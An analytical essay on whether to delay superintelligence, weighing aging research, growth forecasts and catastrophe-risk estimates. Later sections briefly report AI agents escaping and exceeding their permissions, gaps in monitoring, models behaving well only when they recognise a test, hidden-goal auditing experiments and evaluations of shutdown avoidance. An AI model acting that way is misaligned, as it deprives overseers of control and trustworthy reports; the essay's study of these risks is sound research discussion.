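Such a trial would take a long time even for an excellent drug. Suppose a drug halves the speed of aging and does nothing else. After one year, the people taking it would have a death rate only about 4 percent lower than the people on placebo. After eight years, it would be 29 percent lower. Researchers would need a very large trial to detect the early difference or a very long one to let it grow. A treatment that reversed aging would be much easier to test, because 80-year-olds who took it would soon be dying at the rate of younger people.

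Researchers could save time if they had a reliable measure of how fast a person is aging, which Amodei considers the most important missing tool. Several "aging clocks" already estimate biological age from blood proteins and other markers. Insilico Medicine claims that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six of these clocks. But the patients had a serious lung disease, and a drug that made them less ill might lower the readings without slowing aging in anyone else. Nobody knows whether people whose readings fall live longer.

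If life expectancy rose to 150, an average 30-year-old would have another 120 years, far fewer than the 1,400 in Bostrom's model. Using 120 in the basic model, with safety progress cutting the risk by 10 percent a year, lowers the launch threshold from 18.6 percent to 12.8 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait then grows from eight months to a little over four years. Amodei thinks people who live to 150 might survive long enough to benefit from further advances and live as long as they want, but he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

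### How much medical progress would survive a ban?

Rentosertib and Mprosevir were developed with the kind of narrow AI that Yudkowsky proposes using, instead of superintelligence, to help the sick. A ban on superintelligence would not have stopped either project.

MIRI's limits on computation would permit most of these tools too. AlphaFold 2, a Nobel Prize-winning system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^22 operations to train by outside estimates, so its developers would not have had to report the run. Some newer biological models are much larger. ESM3, which designs new proteins, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train in 2024. This is slightly above the ceiling, so the developers of a similar model would need an exception from the treaty council. Researchers could also keep using existing general models, for example to read papers, write code and plan experiments.

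A ban would still prevent most of what Amodei forecasts. His tenfold speed-up comes from AI that does a biologist's whole job, including inventing methods, choosing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. He stresses that he does not mean AI as a tool for analyzing data. A system that good at biology would probably be good at other sciences too, including the design of better AI, so regulators might find it hard to allow such a system while banning superintelligence.

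The disease that is 40 years from a cure shows what narrow AI could save. If superintelligence makes research ten times as fast, a launch today brings the cure in year 4. The table gives the year in which the cure would arrive under a ban, depending on how much narrow AI speeds up research in the meantime:

| Speed of research during the ban | Ten-year ban | Forty-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | Year 13 | Year 40 |
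| Twice as fast | Year 12 | Year 20 |
| Five times as fast | Year 8 | Year 8 |

If narrow AI doubled the pace of research, the loss would fall from nine years of deaths to eight under a ten-year ban, and from 36 years to 16 under a forty-year ban. Narrow AI therefore matters most to people who want a long ban. There is little sign so far that it has doubled the pace of medicine as a whole. Shortening an early step by a few years does not halve the time to a cure if trials take as long as before and most drugs still fail.

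Advocates of speed and of restraint disagree about what mainly limits medical progress. If it is a lack of ideas, millions of superhuman researchers would be extremely valuable, and narrow AI would be a poor substitute. If it is a shortage of experiments, trial volunteers and clinics, superintelligence would speed progress less, and governments could do more of the work without it. AI has already made drug molecules easier to find, but patients still wait for trials, which supports the second view for the next several years. This is much weaker evidence about treatments for aging, because scientists don't yet know what to make.

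### If fewer people died while they waited

Medical progress during a ban would also make it reasonable to wait longer for a safe superintelligence. Halving the yearly death rate in Bostrom's basic model, or cutting it to a tenth, gives much longer waits. The table assumes 10 percent yearly safety progress and a death rate that falls at the start of the wait:

| Yearly chance of dying before the launch | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% |
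|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1.25% | 10.0% | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| 0.25% | 1.7% | 24 years | 32 years |

In Bostrom's example, a treatment that slows age-related decline by 90 percent within five years makes a 50-year wait about as safe as a wait of a little under 10 years is now. If the treatment cuts the death rate itself by 90 percent, people spend 5 years at the old death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, which is the same as 9.5 years at the old rate. In his model, about 21 percent of them would die during the wait, compared with about 71 percent without the treatment.

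But slowing a person's decline by 90 percent would not remove 90 percent of their risk of death. A 70-year-old with a 2 percent yearly risk who aged at a tenth of the normal speed would keep roughly that risk, instead of having it double every eight years. Over the 50 years, they would have about an 84 percent chance of dying, compared with 27 percent over 10 years today. A 30-year-old with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would have about a 9 percent chance of dying, compared with less than 2 percent over 10 years today. Both would be far better off than without the treatment, but neither could wait 50 years with it as safely as 10 years without it. The example works for old people only if the treatment also reverses much of the aging that has already happened.

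Lower mortality has less effect on how long people should wait if they are impatient for a better life. Suppose medicine cuts the death rate before the launch to the level Bostrom expects afterward, so that superintelligence would no longer extend anyone's life. If it would still make life twice as good, and people discount the future at 3 percent a year, they should wait about five years when the initial risk is 20 percent and about 14 years when it is 50 percent. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the waits are about 11 and 19 years. Bostrom concludes that even people who had stopped dying could have good reason to launch eventually, if safety kept improving and life afterward would be much better.

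He thinks a treatment for aging is more likely to come before AGI if AGI is still several decades away, as it would be under a long ban. Early in the ban, though, people would still die at close to today's rate, and those already old would have to hope the treatment arrived in time.

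## How much output would a year of delay forgo?

The economy would keep growing during a ban, so the output lost to a delay depends on how much faster it would grow with superintelligence than without it.

Suppose output grows by 2 percent a year before a launch and 10 percent a year afterward. If the launch happens today, output in ten years is 2.59 times its present level. If it happens a year from now, output grows by 2 percent in the first year and 10 percent in each of the other nine, reaching 2.41 times its present level. That is about 7 percent less, and this percentage gap remains for as long as output keeps growing at 10 percent. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster growth.

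| Growth after launch | Output in ten years, launch today | Output in ten years, launch a year late | Loss | Delay in reaching any given level of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.34 times | 1.33 times | 1% | 4 months |
| 10% | 2.59 times | 2.41 times | 7% | 9½ months |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 10.8 times | 22% | 11 months |

A delayed economy catches up if the fast growth eventually ends. Suppose superintelligence brings twenty years of 10 percent growth, after which growth returns to 2 percent. A year's delay starts the same twenty years one year later, and the delayed economy catches up completely in year 21. The shortfall in any year depends on how fast the economy would have been growing that year without the delay. If superintelligence raises incomes once and growth then returns to normal, a year's delay costs people one year of the extra income.

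### Small savings or explosive growth

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest forecasts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimates that over ten years AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. For example, if AI cut costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 4 percent of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.6 percent. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the total GDP gain over the decade as 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

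Acemoglu based this estimate on what AI could already do or might soon do, not on superintelligence, so most of the gain would still occur under a ban.

The research organization Epoch AI built a model, *GATE* (2025), in which growth can become explosive. People invest part of the economy's output in chips and AI research, which lets AI take over more tasks and adds more "digital workers" to each one. Output then rises and pays for further investment. Human workers take decades to raise and train, but companies can add digital workers as fast as they can build chips and improve algorithms.

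In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent of them. They then assume that investors are uncertain, that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

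Potlogea and Ho do not treat these as precise predictions. They call the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* points out that the model lets AI without a body replace people at every task, though in practice many tasks would need robots. But the model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would add to growth.

### The tasks AI cannot do

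Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* why growth might speed up much more slowly. They call the tasks that machines cannot yet do "weak links", because these tasks limit what the whole economy can produce. For example, a builder who can get perfect architectural plans instantly still has to wait for the electrician.

How tightly the weak links limit output depends on how easily people can substitute one task for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI could do an unlimited amount of the tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by:

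- (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. They assume that cognitive work makes up a third of the economy, so unlimited cognitive work would raise output by a little under a fifth. Even if AI could do 95 percent of all tasks without limit, output would rise only about 3.6-fold. If substitution is easier, with σ at 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output.

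If superintelligence provided only unlimited cognitive work, a year's delay would forgo at most a fifth of one year's output. But a superintelligence could also invent better machines for the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that faster case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the equations must fail before then.

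These figures come from a preliminary draft, and neither case describes superintelligence directly. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because automation could come sooner than Jones assumes. The two disagree mainly about how quickly machines could take over the last tasks, many of which involve physical work or caring for people.

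Because of weak links, the harms of AI may also arrive before most of the benefits. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the great majority of weak links, while an attacker needs to break only one. A criminal using an AI with superhuman programming ability could attack the financial system long before AI had made anyone much richer. If so, a delay would give up little growth in the first years after a launch.

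### Tools compared with agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, provides the closest estimate of what a ban would cost. Sytsma compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers and make copies of itself. He ran 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045 with different assumptions. Growth averaged 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent with tools and 5.8 percent with agents.

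By 2045, the economy with agents is on average about 3.6 times as large as the one with tools. A few simulations with enormous growth raise that average. The median growth rate with agents is 4.6 percent a year, which after twenty years would make the economy about 1.65 times as large as the one with tools.

Sytsma also calculates the value of having self-copying agents one year sooner. With future value discounted at 8 percent a year, his median estimate is 0.6 of a year's GDP, or about 5 percent of a year's GDP for each month. The middle 90 percent of his estimates run from 0.2 to 3.8 times a year's GDP.

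His method overstates the cost of a delay because it moves all growth forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. At his median rates, ordinary growth makes up over two-fifths of each year's increase. Removing it lowers the median cost to roughly 0.35 of a year's GDP, or about $30,000 per American. By Jones's reasoning, the average American should pay up to $100,000 to lower extinction risk by one percentage point, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.3 points. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and leaves such risks out of his simulations, but he too says preventing a catastrophe could easily justify giving up the extra growth.

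Most economists expect less growth than the explosive models imply. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast for growth by 2050 was only 3.5 percent. The experts disagreed more about how AI this capable would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

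The table shows how much lower output would be after a one-year delay, in any year when the economy would otherwise have been growing at the forecast rate. It assumes 2 percent growth during the delay. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 18 percent forecast, quoted in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), assumes that AI can do all work within twenty years.

| Forecast | Growth rate | Output lost to a one-year delay |
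|---|---|---|
| Economists, if AI advances rapidly | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Sytsma's agents, median | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Sytsma's agents, average | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| GATE with added obstacles, 40% of tasks | 12% | 9% |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | 18% | 14% |
| GATE, 50–70% of tasks | 30% | 22% |

### What the 2026 data show

Programming is one of the jobs that AI has changed most, but the gains get smaller at each step from writing code to people using the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With successive generations of AI tools, the developers' coding activity rose by 180 percent, but they started only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps across four large app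 marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

They attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. A superintelligence might also do the human steps, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. But the lack of extra use suggests that customers' time and interest may also limit the gains, and faster production would not remove that limit.

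Companies report a similar pattern. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had affected their organization's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Both figures reflect respondents' own judgments. A company can also become more productive without earning more, for example if competition forces it to lower its prices.

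Across the United States, output per hour of work in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter alone, but a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The past year's growth was therefore about average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release. AI may have contributed, but a gain as small as the one Acemoglu estimates would be impossible to detect in these figures.

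Such data can show how quickly companies adopt AI and which human steps slow them down, but we can learn much less from them about a system that could do nearly all intellectual work. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve at their usual historical rate, an economy where AI eventually takes over every task looks the same for 75 years as one where it never does, even though growth eventually explodes in the first and falls below today's rate in the second. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore consistent with either outcome.

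### What existing models would still deliver

People could keep using existing AI models under the proposed bans, and many companies have barely begun to reorganize around them, so growth from these models should not count as a cost of the ban. Karger and colleagues cite estimates of how much AI of roughly the present kind could add. The OECD expects it to raise labor productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. Researchers using the Penn Wharton Budget Model expect it to raise GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035.

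If existing models raise annual growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent, the economy after twenty years is about 10 percent larger than it would be without them. In the twentieth year, that extra output is nearly half of what superintelligence would have added if it had brought 3 percent growth, but only about 3 percent of what it would have added at 10 percent growth. Existing models are therefore a reasonable substitute only if superintelligence would have raised growth only slightly.

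The loss also depends on what else a ban prohibits. In GATE and Sytsma's simulations, growth speeds up when AI can do people's jobs, which does not require AI far better than the best humans. A ban on superintelligence alone could in principle allow much of this growth, but MIRI's limit on computation would probably prevent most of it. Allowing AGI would preserve more growth but make the ban harder to enforce.

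### Poor countries have more to lose, if the gains reach them

The same lost output does more harm in a poor country, because an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so losing $100 a year would reduce their consumption by a quarter of one percent. The same loss would reduce the consumption of someone living on $3 a day by about 9 percent. With log utility, the poorer person loses about 37 times as much well-being, and with a γ of 2, more than 1,000 times as much. Very poor people also spend extra income on food, clean water and medical care, so slower growth can shorten their lives.

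About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If superintelligence made their incomes grow by 10 percent a year instead of 2, a year's delay would mean that someone who now lives on $3 a day would have an annual income about $200 lower after ten years. But superintelligence could make the world much richer without making these people richer. Sytsma simulates a single advanced economy and says he cannot tell whether countries that fell behind would catch up by importing the technology.

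Poor countries would need access to the AI, along with the electricity and equipment to use it. Evidence from programming is fairly encouraging. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, which has a modest and shrinking lead over other countries. But programmers already have computers and internet connections, which many of the poorest people lack.

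People in poor countries would also need a way to earn a living. Several countries escaped poverty by using cheap labor to make goods for export, which would stop working if machines became cheaper than their workers. Karger and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that AI could close off this route and concentrate profits in the richest economies. In Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18 percent growth, wages fall by about 85 percent. People who own no shares or land might then gain only from cheaper goods and better public services, unless governments taxed the new wealth and gave them some of it.

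World output is more than $110 trillion a year. One percent of it would give each of those 800 million people about $1,400, enough to more than double their incomes. Richer countries have not agreed to transfer that much. If superintelligence made the world ten times richer, the same payment would take a tenth of one percent of output. Governments might then be more willing to pay, but they would still have to agree to do so.

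## How much safety does a year of delay buy?

Death rates and growth forecasts give a rough idea of what a year of delay would lose. The safety gained depends on today's probability of catastrophe and the rate of safety progress. Nobody has measured either, and Bostrom's timing formula gives answers ranging from launching immediately to waiting for decades, depending on the guesses used.

### Estimates of the risk today

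Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so researchers can only ask people to judge the risk. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Other respondents gave a median chance of 10 percent that this would happen because people could not control the AI. Loss of control is only one route to such a disaster, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Many respondents probably had no firm estimate and reacted to the wording.

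McAleese cites two older surveys. In the 2014 survey, experts put the chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe at 18 percent on average. In the 2016 survey, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, the same as in 2023, though AI had improved enormously in between.

Forecasters disagree even more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. After long discussions, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

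Individual estimates are hard to compare because they concern different events. Barnett puts the chance that all intelligent life from Earth, including AIs, goes extinct this century at around 1 percent. He puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 percent. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control dangerous AI, puts the same chance at about 6 percent but thinks AIs are much more likely to take power without killing everyone.

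| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Barnett | AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years | 4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | 5% |
| Greenblatt | AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years | 6% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI this century | 10% |
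| Greenblatt | AI takes power against its developers' wishes, if AI transforms the world | 30% |
| McAleese | Existential catastrophe if superintelligence had arrived in 2022 | 50% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Nearly certain |

The timing formula needs the risk of a launch now, which only the last two rows give. A forecast of extinction by 2100 also accounts for safety work in the meantime and the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by then. Someone might think that a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, that safety work will lower this to 10 percent by the time superintelligence is possible, and that superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century. This person would put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 8 percent (80 percent of 10 percent). Using that 8 percent in the formula as today's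 risk would badly understate the case for waiting.

Ord put the risk at 10 percent, assuming that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce it. McAleese thought the risk might be 90 percent or higher with no alignment work. Researchers had done a little by 2022, so he chose 50 percent, between that figure and Ord's.

### Greenblatt and Barnett on what a pause would achieve

Barnett argues that supporting faster AI makes sense for anyone who believes either that catastrophe is unlikely or that delay would do little to prevent it, and he believes both. In online exchanges with Greenblatt, he wrote that he was very skeptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce the risk, which he puts at 4 percent. He doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would lower existential risk by more than a tiny amount. He thinks safety researchers learn mainly from new systems and from seeing how people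 use them, and that a pause would cut off this feedback. He also thinks the theoretical work popular on the forum LessWrong has done almost nothing to make existing AI safer. He acknowledged that he had said little to justify his doubts about long delays.

Greenblatt thinks a pause of five years or less could roughly halve the risk. He means a pause that would start when AIs could do all the work relevant to safety, and that would stop only improvements in their general ability. Companies could keep deploying their existing AIs, and perhaps make them cheaper and faster, so much of the feedback Barnett values would continue.

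His main reason is that progress may be extremely fast at that point. AIs that match human AI researchers could build far more capable successors in less than a year, and possibly in under four months. Researchers would then have only a few months with the systems that matter most, and he guesses that developers would spend only about 7 percent of their effort on alignment. If they had two extra years and spent 70 percent of their effort on alignment, they would have about ten times as long and devote ten times the share of effort. Total alignment work would increase about a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings. To halve the risk, each doubling would need to remove only about a tenth of the remaining risk.

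Greenblatt estimates that such a two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half or perhaps a third. He would slow development only as much as necessary to leave at least two and a half years between AIs that match human researchers and AIs that far surpass them, and would not pause at all if progress were going to be that slow anyway.

Greenblatt replied that hardly anyone still relied on LessWrong theory. He counted about seven posts on empirical research and none on theory among the forum's 32 most popular AI posts of 2024. He also pointed out that doubts about early safety work make work on the most capable systems look more important, which favors a late pause.

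They also disagree about how power would be distributed. Barnett fears that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would make the world much less free. Greenblatt thinks that a very fast transition would give a few people enormous power before anyone else could react, and that a slowdown of one or two years would therefore probably spread power more widely.

Both men's figures imply a break-even point. For Greenblatt, if only people now alive count, a takeover is about as bad as 60 percent of them dying, and a year's delay is about as bad as 0.5 percent dying. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of takeover by about 0.8 percentage points, roughly a fortieth of the present risk. His two-year pause would lower it by 10 to 15 points, at least six times the reduction needed to justify a delay of that length. When he also counts the long-term future and the chance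 that a war or other shock during the delay leaves AI in worse hands, he would accept a year's delay to lower existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points.

Barnett estimates the risk at 4 percent, which leaves much less for a delay to remove. By the simple count of deaths, a year of delay must lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to break even, nearly a fifth of his estimate. Even if it eliminated the risk, a delay of more than about five years would not break even.

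But Barnett's low estimate of the risk does not by itself rule out a short pause. If two years of safety work halved a 4 percent risk, the expected share of people alive today who would live to benefit from superintelligence would rise from 96 percent to about 96.5 percent. If halving the risk took five years, the share would fall to about 94 percent. So the rate of safety progress matters even to someone who shares Barnett's view of the danger.

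The next table converts these judgments into yearly rates. It assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone and that superintelligence would otherwise prevent every death.

| Judgment | Fall in risk per year | Waiting a year saves lives if today's risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, one point a year from 50% | 2% | 27% |
| Bostrom's slower rate before AGI exists | 5% | 13% |
| Greenblatt, five years halve the risk | 13% | 5.5% |
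| Greenblatt, two years cut it by a third | 18% | 4% |
| Greenblatt, two years halve it | 29% | 2.5% |

Barnett gave no yearly rate. At 1 percent a year, the threshold would be 43 percent, more than ten times his estimate.

Greenblatt's rates apply only to the stage he wants to prolong, so they are weak support for a ban that starts now. MIRI's ceiling on computation would probably prevent anyone from building the AIs he wants researchers to work with. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that the risk of takeover ranges from 7 percent if international cooperation provides ten years for safety work to 75 percent if developers make almost no effort. Much of that difference comes from how hard people try, so a ten-year ban with little safety research would not bring the risk down to 7 percent. He also thinks people should concentrate on the cases where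 a leading company has only months to spare, or where a small team inside a company has to manage with little support.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, wants roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development under an agreement between the United States and China. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the economy might still double every year during his slowdown, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If the economy did grow that fast, his slowdown would give up far less growth than a complete halt of the same length.

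### What researchers can measure so far

McAleese's figure of one percentage point a year is a guess about average progress. He expected early progress to be faster because researchers solve the easiest problems first, but he also expected that there would be more researchers later and that they would know more about the design of the first superintelligence. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out.

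In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers reduced ten alignment failures chosen for the study. This is some evidence against Barnett's view that research would stall during a pause. If AI systems can do useful alignment work on existing models, they could continue that work while nobody trained larger ones. Astra's better behavior on OpenAI's break-in test is another sign of progress.

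The escapes by OpenAI's agents that year, and the gaps outside evaluators found in the company's monitoring, were less encouraging. Developers fixed many of these problems but found some only after an agent had gone beyond what it was allowed to do.

Nobody can convert any of this into a yearly fall in the chance of catastrophe, because nobody knows how much of the risk comes from failures researchers already know about. They can work on a failure only after they have noticed it and found a way to test for it. Suppose known failures account for a fifth of a 20 percent risk, and researchers eliminate nine-tenths of that share. The overall risk falls only to 16.4 percent. If known failures account for nearly all of the risk, the same work lowers it to about 2 percent.

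Training a model to pass a test can also teach it to behave well only when it recognizes the test. And companies give better models more work and more freedom. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often per task as the old one but does a hundred times as many tasks, it causes ten times as many incidents. A single failure by a much more capable system could also do far more damage.

### Why progress might jump when a pause ends

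Barnett's doubts imply that a pause might achieve little. Bostrom, among others, also raises the objection that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended. McAleese calls the stored-up computing power a "hardware overhang" and lists it among the things that could raise the risk from AI. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has similarly objected to slowing AI down, arguing that the stored-up progress would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

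The jump could be large. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued through a five-year ban, developers would need only about 1/180 as much computation at the end. A model trained at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then be about as good as one that takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP today. Better chips would also make computation cheaper.

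Developers could cancel the benefit of a ban by moving so quickly afterward that researchers had less time with each new system. At Bostrom's rates, safety work done before AGI exists removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, so five years of it would lower a 50 percent risk to about 39 percent. The burst of progress he expects once researchers have the finished system would then cut that almost in half, to about 20 percent. Without the ban, the burst alone would lower the risk from 50 percent to about 26 percent. But if developers rushed after the ban, the burst might remove only a third of the remaining risk, leaving about 26 percent, the same as with no ban.

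A ban could cover chips and research too, as MIRI's agreement does. In an online discussion, one supporter of a pause assumed that the resources needed to build a dangerous system would fall by a factor of about three each year, and proposed lowering the legal limit to match. After five years, the limit would be about 1/300 of its original level, so more and more ordinary research would need permission.

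Limits on hardware alone do not stop developers from finding better methods. American export controls kept the most powerful chips from Chinese companies, yet DeepSeek trained a model near the state of the art on weaker ones. But a low cap on computation might slow the discovery of better methods more than the eight-month figure suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the past gain in efficiency to methods that help most in large training runs, and found that small models had improved far more slowly. Developers who could not run large experiments would also have more trouble learning which ideas work at scale. Nobody has tested this with a long international halt, and the company pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks.

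Restricting research would also be much more intrusive than inspecting data centers. An online critic of Kokotajlo's plan argued that only vetted people should have access to the most important research, with criminal penalties for sharing it. Kokotajlo instead wants the ideas to be public. Openness would help outsiders check a company's safety work, but it would also help anyone who wanted to break the agreement.

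Governments could instead make the restart gradual. *We're not ready*, an essay from 2023, proposes letting developers advance a little whenever they can show that the next step carries negligible risk of catastrophe, then stopping them again. This would prevent a single large jump and give researchers time to study each new system. But according to the essay, the pauses and small steps could plausibly take decades in total, which could greatly increase the number of people who die waiting.

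*AI pause can be the best course of action* argues for pausing even if the risk of ruin is only 5 percent, and suggests judging a pause by the best version campaigners could realistically get. That standard is fair, but it applies to the benefits of a pause as well as its side effects. A treaty that limited data centers but not research might be easier to get than MIRI's agreement, but it would also be more likely to end in a sudden jump in capabilities.

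### What would narrow the disagreement

More forecasts would probably not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its worried and skeptical groups which events before 2030 would do most to change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer is expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

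Experiments on safety work itself could be more informative. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them what to look for. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth had less access to the model and its training data. Researchers could repeat the exercise with many different flaws, giving some teams a week and others six months. If the teams with six months found far more flaws, that would support Greenblatt's belief in the value of extra time, whereas a small difference would strengthen Barnett's doubts. However, these would be flaws that people had planted, and a superintelligence might develop ones that nobody thought of.

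An experiment more relevant to a ban would be to develop safety methods using only older, weaker models, then apply them unchanged to a much more capable one. If the methods still worked, years of research before superintelligence could make it much safer. If they failed on each new generation, most of the useful work could not be done until the dangerous system existed, and a ban that began earlier would add little safety in return for the lives lost during the delay.

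Companies could also publish how much AI is speeding up their own research. Greenblatt's case for a pause is strongest if AIs could go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within a year. If the figures showed that this would take five years, then under his rule there should be no slowdown.

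## Whose interests count, and who decides?

Two people who agree on how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast safety work lowers the danger could still prefer launch dates decades apart. One may count only people alive today while the other also cares whether humanity survives, or one may be 80 and the other 30. Bostrom's model gives a single date for everyone. Most of the ethical objections to his paper concern what that date leaves out and who would have the right to impose it on others.

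### What people want besides longer lives

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves out what people want besides long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also complained that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient, who normally decides whether to have the operation, and puts a utilitarian planner in charge.

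Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thought love for children was a reason to wait, but pointed out that people also love their parents, who have less time left. On understanding the world, he replied that most people already use devices they can't explain, and that AI might explain things better. He left the wish that humanity should survive to a separate analysis, which he had postponed and said he might never write. This last answer is the weakest, because people alive now have that wish, so an account of their interests could include it without counting future people.

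Counting the value people place on humanity's survival can greatly change how long it is best to wait before launching superintelligence. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly safety progress, the best wait is eight months. Leaving aside other dangers to humanity, it grows to about 17 months if each person also values humanity's survival as much as 140 more years of their own life, a tenth of what a successful launch would give them. If they value it as much as 1,400 more years, the best wait is about seven years.

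Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to the framework itself. He thinks a calculation that counts only the welfare of people now alive, and assumes that only AI could make them immortal, can only lead to the conclusion that humanity should gamble everything. He compared it to advising someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't mind killing others to do so, a goal he called "deeply sociopathic". He added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim chances of immortality.

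He is right about the version of the model in which people must launch now or never, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 certain years. By the same reasoning, a medieval king should have let his alchemists try something with a 3 percent chance of making everyone young for centuries and a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, even though we would then almost certainly never have been born.

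When people can wait, counting only those now alive doesn't always favor launching at once. At the actual death rate, if the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, it favors waiting more than 11 years. Counting only those now alive has more effect on how much risk people accept at launch than on whether they wait. They would launch once the risk fell to 6 percent, whereas someone who wanted only to maximize humanity's chance of survival would wait until it fell to about 1 percent.

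Another participant thought the charge of sociopathy was unfair. They said that some people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold person-affecting views, because they doubt that creating new happy people helps anyone while existing people suffer. The participant thought Kulveit's objection was better, since existing people care about more than their own welfare.

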